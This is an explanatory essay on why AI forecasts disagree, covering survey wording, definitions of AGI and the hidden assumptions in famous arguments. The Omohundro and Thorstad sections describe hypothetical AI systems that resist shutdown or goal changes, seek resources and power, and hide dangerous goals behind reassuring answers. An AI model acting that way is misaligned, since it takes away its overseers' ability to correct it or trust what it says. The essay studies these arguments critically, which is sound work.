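# Why expert forecasts about AI talk past each other, and how to tell whether a forecaster has relevant expertise

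## Kinds of AI forecast and the people who make them

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted how well machines would be able to pass for human in conversation by 2000. Since then, computer scientists, philosophers, journalists and company heads have given dates for advances in AI, warned about them, or denied that they would happen. Policymakers now routinely consult these forecasters and get very different answers.

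Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) also write, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, that competing experts too often make broad arguments that "fly past each other". Readers are then left to choose by taste, prior opinion or admiration for one of the speakers. The three researchers proposed taking each argument apart until the real point of disagreement is clear, and only then asking who knows about that point.

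In a hypothetical panel discussion about whether AI will discover most new medicines by 2040, a computer scientist points out that AI systems have kept improving at the scientific tasks they are tested on, and that people who expected the improvement to stop have been wrong several times. A pharmacologist replies that most compounds that look promising in the laboratory fail in patients, and that earlier tools that were supposed to change this did not. Both general points are sound, but most of the audience leaves with the same view as before, because the computer scientist hasn't addressed the failures in patients and the pharmacologist hasn't addressed whether a far more capable system would fail as the earlier tools did.

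Both speakers rely on a hidden assumption, a premise their argument depends on but that they leave unstated. The computer scientist assumes that medicine is short of good candidate compounds. The pharmacologist assumes that AI will not much change the failure rate in patients. Stating these assumptions leads to a narrower question, which is whether compounds that came from AI fail in human trials less often than others. This question is a crux for a speaker if the answer would change their view on the larger dispute. It is much easier to study than the future of medicine. It also makes different expertise relevant, because people who run clinical trials know things about it that even a very successful career in machine learning doesn't teach.

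Experts do disagree about medicines. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, put a version of the question to a panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. When informed people disagree this much, we need to explain why they so seldom address each other's arguments, and whose judgement deserves weight when they don't.

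### Four types of forecast and six ways to reach one

A forecast is a claim about the future of AI that events could show to be right or wrong. Armstrong and colleagues called this a "prediction" and defined it broadly. A claim counts if people who accept it and people who reject it expect to see different things. Claims of impossibility therefore count, just as the law of conservation of energy counts as a forecast that no perpetual-motion machine will ever run. By "AI" they meant a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a human's, which is now less ambiguously called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

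They sorted forecasts into four types. Timelines attach a date to a milestone, such as an AI passing the Turing test by 2000. Scenarios describe what will follow if certain conditions hold, such as that a human-level AI would put masses of ordinary people out of work if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans claim that a course of action would succeed, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. The fourth type covers problems with particular approaches and claims about the field as a whole, such as the claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

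Scenarios and plans are both conditional forecasts. They concern what will happen if some stated thing happens first, which makes them harder to prove wrong than timelines. Anyone could check Turing's prediction once its date had passed, but the claim about unemployment can't be tested until somebody builds the cheap, copyable machine. A person can firmly believe that claim while expecting the machine to be a century away. So when one expert offers a date and another offers a scenario, they may not be contradicting each other.

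Forecasters also differ in how they arrive at their claims. Armstrong and colleagues listed six methods, which they called a loose scheme.

| Method | What the forecaster does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Works out the result from the causes at work | From the momentum and energy of two colliding bodies, a physicist calculates where they will go |
| Non-causal model | Extends a trend without knowing what drives it | Moore's law: the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling about every two years |
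| Outside view | Groups the case with similar past cases and expects it to go the same way | Many measures of computing have grown exponentially, so AI will too |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from concepts to what is possible or what stands in the way | A machine could not recognise the truth of a certain logical statement about itself, so AI is impossible |
| Expert judgement | Uses a trained feel for the field to bridge gaps in the argument | An AI researcher judges that human-level AI needs a particular amount of computing power |
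| Non-expert judgement | Bridges the same gaps without training in the subject | A celebrated historian names the decade in which human-level AI will arrive |

People often mix these methods, which can hide a forecast's most important assumption. Suppose an expert thinks that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain level of power, and uses Moore's law to find the year. Moore's law supplies only the date when computers reach that level. The whole forecast depends on the expert's own judgement that this level is enough for AI, even though it looks like the extension of a well-documented trend. The outside view has a similar weakness, because forecasters rarely justify their choice of which past cases to group together.

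On the invented panel, the computer scientist extended a trend, while the pharmacologist took an outside view, basing a forecast on how earlier tools had performed. Both methods are reasonable, but neither panelist can weaken the other's case by repeating their own evidence. They first need to discuss whether the new systems really resemble the earlier tools.

Armstrong and colleagues counted experts who speak outside their own field as non-experts, and they expected eminent physicists, mathematicians and chief executives to be generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else. Such people can still make good forecasts, but those forecasts have to be judged on their stated reasoning, because the speaker's reputation cannot make up for a weak premise.

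### Domain experts and superforecasters

A domain expert is someone trained in the subject a question is about, so whether a person is one depends on the question. An economist who studies wages is a domain expert on how automation affects pay, but a layperson on how language models learn.

Superforecasters are generalists whose forecasts in past tournaments were among the most accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators first used the name for the top 2% of participants in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The company Good Judgment Inc. has since added people who do very well in its own open contests. Most of the tournament questions had short horizons. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the research director of the Forecasting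 Research Institute gave examples such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, and whether a country would see protests. Superforecasters stay accurate on such questions from year to year, but it is much less certain whether their skill carries over to technical subjects or to events decades away.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who is also a co-author of the institute's research, explained how he estimated the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving vehicles would provide. He first checked what counted as ride-hailing and whether the official definition of a self-driving vehicle might change before the deadline. He started from the share at the end of 2024, which was 0.27%. Other technologies had spread slowly at first and then fast, and after looking at them he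 settled on a doubling every year. This gave about 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. Then he imagined that his forecast had turned out to be wrong and asked why. A permissive government might let Tesla activate a large fleet at once, or a bad accident might lead to restrictive rules and delay growth by a year.

The median expert on the same panel expected 7.3% in 2027, more than three times his figure. Mayland guessed that he had given more weight to regulation and to the physical work of expanding from city to city. Very little of his reasoning drew on knowledge of how the vehicles work, which could be a strength or a weakness depending on what decides the outcome.

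One standard for judging any forecaster is calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But calibration is not enough by itself. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

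Researchers therefore use scores that also reward a forecaster for distinguishing wet days from dry ones. The best known is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no event, it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A 30% forecast of rain scores 0.09 on a dry day and 0.49 on a wet one. The score also encourages honesty, because overstating or understating one's confidence worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

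### The people in LEAP and the XPT

Much of the recent evidence about AI forecasters comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the institute launched in June 2025 and repeats roughly every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the eighth round, in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer.

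The first three rounds drew 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues selected prominent experts because they wanted those whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. The 76 computer scientists came largely from lists of the most-cited authors and of top-rated papers at leading conferences. For the 76 people from industry, the organisers looked to contributors to the most advanced models and to staff of well-funded AI companies. They found the 68 economists through citations, an existing panel of leading US economists and conferences on the economics of AI. The largest group, 119 people, works on AI policy at think tanks and similar institutions. Invitees could also recommend colleagues, which added 172 names to the invitation list.

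The organisers invited 67 superforecasters, supplied by Good Judgment Inc. The public sample consists mostly of people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, and is weighted to match the US population. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters receive $1,000. There are also prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

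People who accept an invitation to forecast AI may differ from those who ignore it, so Murphy and colleagues compared the experts who took part with everyone invited. About 28% of participants had ties to Effective Altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective Altruism is a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, and many people in it work on risks from AI. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of participants. Reweighting the groups to correct for these differences barely changed the overall results, though weights can correct only for traits that the organisers recorded. All four professional groups on the panel also answer the same questions, so many of the "experts" answering a question about a mathematics benchmark, for example, are not domain experts.

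The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, had a narrower focus on threats that could kill much or all of humanity, including AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. It brought together 89 superforecasters, again through Good Judgment Inc., and 80 experts. The institute recruited the experts by advertising and approaching academic departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological threats with the institute, warned against treating the 14 specialists in that field as representative of it. Eight were graduate students, and some of the recruitment went through channels used by people already worried about human extinction.

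The same caution applies to the experts as a whole. About 42% of them had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report that a reader quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Another reader put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. A gap between the two groups' forecasts could therefore reflect who signed up and who stayed, as well as what they knew.

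Unlike an ordinary survey, the XPT made its participants argue. They forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally saw what other teams had concluded. At every stage they gave written reasons for their numbers, and the organisers offered money for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that the two groups were about equally accurate on the first 38 questions to resolve, and that both had underestimated AI progress. The experts were more pessimistic about long-run dangers, especially those from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

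## Forecasters who are answering different questions

Two people who give different dates for AI may have different events in mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, listed six things people now mean by their "timelines", including the arrival of a system with some particular ability, the point at which AI takes over AI research, the first effects on the physical world, and the death of everyone. Someone who expects AI to run AI research by 2028 and someone who expects little change in the physical world before 2045 can both be right.

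Much of the apparent disagreement among experts could come from their answering different questions. In a 2023 survey, for example, one population of AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for what seems to be the same event, depending on whether the survey described it in terms of tasks or occupations.

### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

In a verbal dispute, the parties agree on the facts and differ only about what to call them. *Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, takes its main example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and some onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. The onlookers agree about where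 the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so separating the two meanings resolves their dispute.

People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers proposed a test that doesn't require definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, whose truth or falsity would settle at least part of the original argument. If they find one, they have a real disagreement and can argue about that sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was about the word. For example, two people arguing over whether a man is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he used the knife, but two people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet will struggle to find anything about Pluto itself to disagree on.

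If the replacement sentence contains another doubtful word, the parties ban that one too. The test can fail when a language has no other way to express the point. If "good" were the only moral word in English, people who banned it couldn't state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thought such cases were rare, and "AGI" is not one of them, because there are many other ways to describe what a machine can do.

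Many disputes are partly about what words mean and partly about substance. The meaning of a word can itself matter, as when a court decides what counts as murder. It also matters when judges score a forecast, because they must know what counts as the event.

### Banning the word "AGI"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and added that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. Proposed tests go back to Turing's imitation game and differ greatly in what they require.

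Researchers who explain what they mean by AGI mean different things. The journalist George Musser reported several of their views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks today's systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet to learn.

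Agüera y Arcas and Bach disagree mostly about what "AGI" means. Agüera y Arcas can accept that the models learn from enormous amounts of text, and Bach can accept that people can ask them for almost anything. Chalmers suggested numbering the rival meanings in cases like this. AGI₁ could be a system with an open-ended range of uses, and AGI₂ a system that learns better than people do from less reading. The two men could then agree that AGI₁ exists and AGI₂ does not.

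The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejected Brockman's claim, but his main doubt can be stated without mentioning AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the model impressive and accepted its results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI system can work out how unfamiliar environments operate without instructions. The model had scored 63% on the standard setup and 99% with an adapter made for it. Marcus doubted that the ability behind these scores was robust, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. Evidence could settle whether he is right. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have also proposed ten tasks, and they would count success on eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. People who think AGI has arrived can say whether they expect GPT-6 Astra to succeed on eight of them.

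### What the year 2050 refers to

LEAP, the repeated survey of experts and superforecasters, did define AGI in its eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave a probability of 80% on the first question and a year of 2050 on the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80% on the first question, and their median year on the second was 2047.

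The year 2050 in these answers is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so the answers don't imply an even chance of AGI by 2050. A forecaster who held exactly the median views would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

The institute's post gives two versions of its definition of AGI. The main text sets a minimum level of skill and a maximum cost, while a footnote requires more skill and sets no limit on cost. A system that met the cost limit and beat nine in ten professionals, but not the very best, would count as AGI only under the main text. One that beat everyone but cost fifty times as much as human labour would count only under the footnote.

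Neither version resembles the "superhuman AI researcher" that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

| Forecast | Work the AI must be able to do | Standard it must meet | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's AGI, main text | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
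| LEAP's AGI, footnote | The vast majority of non-physical work tasks | Better than top human performance | A commercial system |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research | A company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development |

Because LEAP's main definition says "every", its date depends on whichever profession is hardest to master. An AI system could replace the best AI researchers but still be a poor auditor or architect, and so not meet LEAP's definition of AGI. LEAP also requires a product that customers can buy at a limited price, whereas a company could keep an automated researcher to itself or find it very expensive to run. A majority of the panel must then agree that the product qualifies. So a person could consistently expect the automated researcher in 2027 and LEAP's AGI in 2050, though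 people can really disagree about whether the two will be more than twenty years apart.

### One population, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. Most of the systems discussed above did not exist then, so the dates respondents forecast are now mainly of historical interest. The 2,778 respondents had recently published at six leading venues for AI research, and AI Impacts asked different subsets of them different questions.

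"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" asked 1,714 respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked another 774 about the "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116.

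An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. Yet the 2022 survey also showed the gap, with forecasts of 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation. So did the first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 researchers gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years.

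Grace and colleagues said they did not know the cause, but noted several differences between the two sets of questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then tried to think of a job that machines would take over last, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles. Some of them may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or ignored the instruction about adoption.

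How the researchers combined the answers may also make the gap look larger than it is. They turned each person's answers into a curve of rising probability, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%, so the published years are not a typical respondent's dates. When an average curve rises slowly, a small difference in probability can move the 50% point by decades. At the 10% point, the two forecasts were only ten years apart (2027 and 2037).

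A second comparison in the same survey kept the event the same and changed only the form of the question. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a list of years and asked for the probability that the milestone would be reached by each. They gave the other half a list of probabilities and asked for the years. For machines that can do every task, people given years put the 50% point 34 years away, and people given probabilities put it 17 years away. The researchers didn't know which form gives more accurate answers, so they averaged the two, and a headline date from such a survey depends partly on that choice.

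Even the abbreviation HLMI can mean different things in different surveys. In a 2019 survey that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes, it stood for "human-level machine intelligence" and required machines to beat the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. Anyone who compares "HLMI dates" across surveys without checking the definitions may be comparing different events.

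### The wording error in LEAP's first report

Ambiguous wording can mislead the people who wrote it. In LEAP's first round, the organisers described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The organisers asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, which is different from asking how likely each scenario was.

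The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would occur, but the experts were estimating a share of votes, which is different from a probability of winning. For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

Yarrow Bouchard first raised the problem in November 2025, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. A writer using the name titotal then worked through the consequences and contacted the institute about them.

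Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has probability p. She expects a fraction a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a fraction b to choose it if it doesn't. She should then expect an overall share of pa + (1 − p)b, and the institute's scoring rule rewards her for giving that number. If she thinks the panel will judge perfectly (a = 100%, b = 0%), an answer of 23% means p is 23%. If she expects a to be 90% and b to be 10%, the same answer means p is about 16%. If she expects a to be 90% but b to be 20%, it means p is about 4%. Readers therefore can't work out p from her answer unless they also know what values of a and b she expects.

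The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended asking about votes, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the organisers will be able to count the panel's choices and reward whoever predicted them. titotal accepted that this was a good reason to ask the question, but thought the organisers should also have asked panellists how likely each scenario was.

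The correction could not show which question each panellist had answered. The scenario descriptions filled more than three pages, and one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread what he was supposed to estimate. The error affected one of 18 questions, but that question was among the few about AI progress in general. When the institute asked about AGI in 2026, it again relied on the panel's later opinion, but this time asked for the probability that a majority would agree.

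### Disagreement that better wording does not remove

Experts disagree widely even when they answer the same carefully worded question. In one of LEAP's early rounds, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI would substantially assist in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. "Substantially assist" is open to some interpretation, but hardly enough to explain a 51-point gap.

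Different groups can also give very different dates for the same definition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey of 421 people who joined after seeing it advertised on social media and in a newsletter. The survey used the AI Impacts definition of machines that can do every task, and half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030. The researchers surveyed in 2023 collectively gave even odds of them by 2047. The newer group had seen more recent progress, and people who sign up for such a survey probably follow AI closely. A better definition would not remove these differences in evidence and in who was asked.

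Different definitions also explain only part of the dispute over AGI. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, which requires at least as much skill as LEAP's AGI. They gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, whereas the LEAP panel's median answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039. LEAP's cost limit, its majority requirement and the six months of news between the two forecasts explain part of the difference, but a large gap remains. Forecasts of human extinction also differ widely even when everyone is given the same written definition.

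Experts may not realise how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of their respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much", although the dates researchers gave in the survey varied widely.

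## Broad arguments that rest on unstated assumptions

Experts who agree on the wording of a question can still talk past each other if their arguments rest on different unstated assumptions, as the experts on the invented medicines panel did. Armstrong and colleagues tried their method for finding such assumptions on several well-known forecasts.

### How to take an argument apart

Armstrong and colleagues described their method loosely, but it amounts to six steps:

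1. Find a claim in the argument that events could show to be false.
2. Write down every premise the argument needs to reach that claim, including those its author left out.
3. Separate strong versions of the claim from weak ones, such as "this will happen" from "this could happen".
4. Change the premises one at a time and see whether the conclusion survives.
5. Find the premise that one side accepts and the other rejects.
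6. Ask who has knowledge about that premise.

Looking for a testable claim in an argument often shows that the argument implies less than it seemed to. Bruce Edmonds, for example, built on the "No Free Lunch" theorems in mathematics to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This claim allows for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it implies almost nothing about what AI will be able to do, even though it may sound as if it rules AI out.

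People are tempted to read a broad argument in whichever way suits them. Armstrong and colleagues noted that the philosopher Schopenhauer's guide to winning arguments begins with the trick of stretching an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own. They recommended first looking for the most reasonable testable version of an argument, and only then asking whether it is true.

There are few rules for finding missing premises, and Armstrong and colleagues called the work more an art than a science. If a forecast comes from a mathematical model, an analyst can vary the inputs and see how much the result changes, but a stable result can still be wrong.

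Stating an argument's hidden assumptions usually leaves a more modest forecast, because the argument then applies only to futures in which those assumptions are true. The narrower forecast rules out less, but it is more likely to be true.

### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that AI is impossible. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and fixed rules for deriving statements from them. For any formal system that contains arithmetic, a logician can construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". Proving G would make it false, so a consistent system can't prove G, which means that G is true. Humans can supposedly follow this reasoning and recognise that G is true, even though the system can't prove it. Lucas concluded that no machine could match a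 human mind.

Armstrong and colleagues found an unstated assumption in this argument, that a real program on a real computer behaves like a system that instantly proves everything it can prove. People don't reason like that. They hold contradictory beliefs and still manage quite well, although in standard logic a single contradiction makes it possible to prove anything. If an AI program can also function with contradictions, someone can accept Gödel's theorem and still reject Lucas's conclusion. The two sides disagree about how real programs reason, and a logician's mastery of the theorem doesn't settle that question.

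Lucas could object that he never assumed this, and that speed doesn't matter to his argument because a consistent system will fail to prove its own G however long it runs. Armstrong and colleagues expected such objections. They thought it legitimate to construct assumptions that an author was not aware of making, since the aim is to find the point in dispute, not to help one side win.

This answer is good only if the argument needs the assumption. A simple test is to deny the assumption and check whether the conclusion still follows. Lucas's argument seems to hold even if the program is slow, so he may not need it to be "all-knowing". But he does need its statements to be the theorems of a single consistent system. A program that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects some of them doesn't fit this description, even though its circuits follow fixed rules. Armstrong and colleagues may have overstated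 the assumption, but correcting it doesn't change the dispute.

Lucas's conclusion is also hard to test, because it sets no limit on what a machine can do. Armstrong and colleagues drew a weaker forecast from it: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs." Lucas could reasonably say that this is not his claim. He would not have to give up any of his argument if AI systems turned out to handle self-reference easily.

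The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. He imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for replying to messages in Chinese, a language he didn't know. His argument puts no limits on how well AI can perform, but Armstrong and colleagues drew three forecasts from the intuitions behind it. One was that, all else being equal, a team building an AI from brain-like parts would be more likely to succeed than a team using ordinary programming.

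They accepted that authors may disown forecasts extracted this way, but thought the forecasts were still worth having. That seems right as long as nobody confuses the extracted forecast with the original argument. If the team with ordinary computers wins, that is evidence against an intuition Searle's readers may share, but not against his argument about understanding.

### Omohundro's "AI drives"

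In 2008 Steve Omohundro, who has a background in mathematics and machine learning, argued that AI systems of almost any design would develop certain "drives" that nobody had programmed into them. One of his examples was a superintelligent computer whose only goal is to play chess well. It would have a reason to improve its own design and acquire more computers and money, because these would help it play better. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or giving it a different goal, because either would stop it from playing chess.

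Armstrong and colleagues divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They found his case for the weak claim convincing. Each step toward the drives makes the AI better at achieving its original goal, so nothing in its programming would prevent it from taking that step, and only unusual or carefully designed goals would safely rule the drives out. The strong claim needs several more premises.

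One of these premises concerns a technical kind of rationality called expected-utility maximisation. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and an expected-utility maximiser always chooses the action with the highest average number, weighted by probability. A theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s implies that other agents can exploit anyone who doesn't choose this way. For example, a woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea will pay a penny each time she swaps her drink for one she prefers. After three swaps she has her original drink back and has lost three pence. Omohundro expected AI systems to remove such weaknesses by turning themselves into expected-utility maximisers.

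But an agent that others could exploit in theory may lose very little in practice. Armstrong and colleagues noted that people buy pointless extended warranties but rarely fall for the same blatant trick again and again. Becoming a maximiser is also risky, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the slightest gain in what the function includes. An AI that didn't fully understand its own values might decide against it. A group of agents might also agree not to become maximisers in order to get along. The strong claim therefore assumes that the benefits of becoming a maximiser outweigh these dangers, which is most plausible where competition is fierce.

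Humans are also a problem for the strong claim. If an AI could have any motive that a human can have, the argument for the drives should apply to humans too. Yet many people turn down powerful careers, and few put much effort into becoming more rational. The strong claim therefore requires assuming either that AI systems will have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that these unambitious people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues considered this possible, but found no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

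The argument also assumes that the drives are strong enough to be dangerous, since an AI that wants money might earn it honestly. Armstrong and colleagues thought that an AI with a simple goal might well sacrifice everything else to that goal, and that AI goals were likely to be simple because human morality is hard to write in code. They also thought Omohundro's argument could be useful even if the strong claim is false. AI designers could treat his chess computer as an idealised case, as economists do with the buyers and sellers in supply and demand curves, and explain how their own system differs from it.

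The same division into weak and strong claims is useful for a later form of Omohundro's idea, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates into three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would seek power, and a much stronger one is that they would seek enough of it to permanently disempower humanity if they got it. Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that only the last claim justifies fears of a catastrophe, and that the leading arguments don't establish it. Money, for example, would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

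"Misaligned", the usual word for an AI whose goals are not what people want, has the same ambiguity. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. Thorstad accepts that training will sometimes produce unwanted goals and that people may fail to notice them, but he doubts that the goals will be bad enough for the system to accept the disempowerment of humanity in pursuit of them.

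Thorstad argues in part that AI systems now learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which weakens the old assumption that their goals will be simple. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, it answered that it would not, since its aim would be to save lives and end suffering.

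This conversation is weak evidence about how an AI would behave. A model can describe the right action when asked and then take a different one while working on a task. Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them, and it would give the same reassuring answer. Still, he has narrowed the dispute considerably. Omohundro's supporters and critics can agree that power is useful for most goals. They can then concentrate on which goals training produces and how strongly a system pursues them, which researchers can study in real systems.

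### Imagining a different history

Some forecasts extend a historical pattern without any premises about what causes it. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that humanity had gone through a series of radical changes, in brain size, hunting, farming and industry, and that forecasters could use their timing to predict when the next one would come and how fast it would be. He argued that the next change would come from AI, or at least from computer copies of human brains. Moore's law also extends a past pattern. Critics find such forecasts hard to challenge because their only explicit assumption is that the pattern will continue.

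Armstrong and colleagues suggested a "counterfactual resiliency check", in which the analyst imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the pattern would still have appeared. Hanson's pattern seems easy to disrupt. A different climate could have confined early humans to one region and changed when farming began. The ancient Greeks might have started an industrial revolution, probably a slower one, or Europe might have lacked coal and industrialized much later. If the dates could so easily have been different, they are a poor basis for calculating the next one.

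We can also apply the check by imagining that AI is much easier or harder to build. *Counterfactual resiliency*, a short summary of Armstrong's argument, explains that this could be true without significantly changing earlier history. Hanson's model would then predict the same date for two worlds in which AI arrives at very different times.

Moore's law does better. Armstrong and colleagues could find no reliable way of breaking it as long as technological civilisation survived, and it had already outlasted changes in the underlying technology. But some people have argued that computers in the Soviet Union did not keep to it, so it may rest on an unstated assumption of a free market. Ray Kurzweil's much broader law of accelerating returns does as badly as Hanson's model.

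One reader of Armstrong's longer post, *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, objected that the comparison with Moore's law was unfair. Moore described a trend in a precisely defined quantity with accurate data, and as far as the reader knew, he had not used it to predict the distant future. This is a good point, because Hanson's model relies on a handful of unique events, and many people would trust it less than Moore's law even without imagining alternative histories.

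The check also depends on the analyst's beliefs about history, which may be wrong. Hanson could reply that economic growth follows some deep regularity and that the Greeks could never have industrialised. Armstrong and colleagues expected the exercise to count sometimes against the model and sometimes against the accepted view of history. In this case the two sides would at least know that they disagree about how much of economic history is accident, a question that economic historians know more about than AI researchers do.

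### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made many of his own argument's assumptions explicit. He broke the case for fearing a loss of control over AI into six premises and gave a probability for each. He warned that the numbers were rough and unstable, but thought they would make disagreement more productive than phrases like "significant risk".

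The premises are about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

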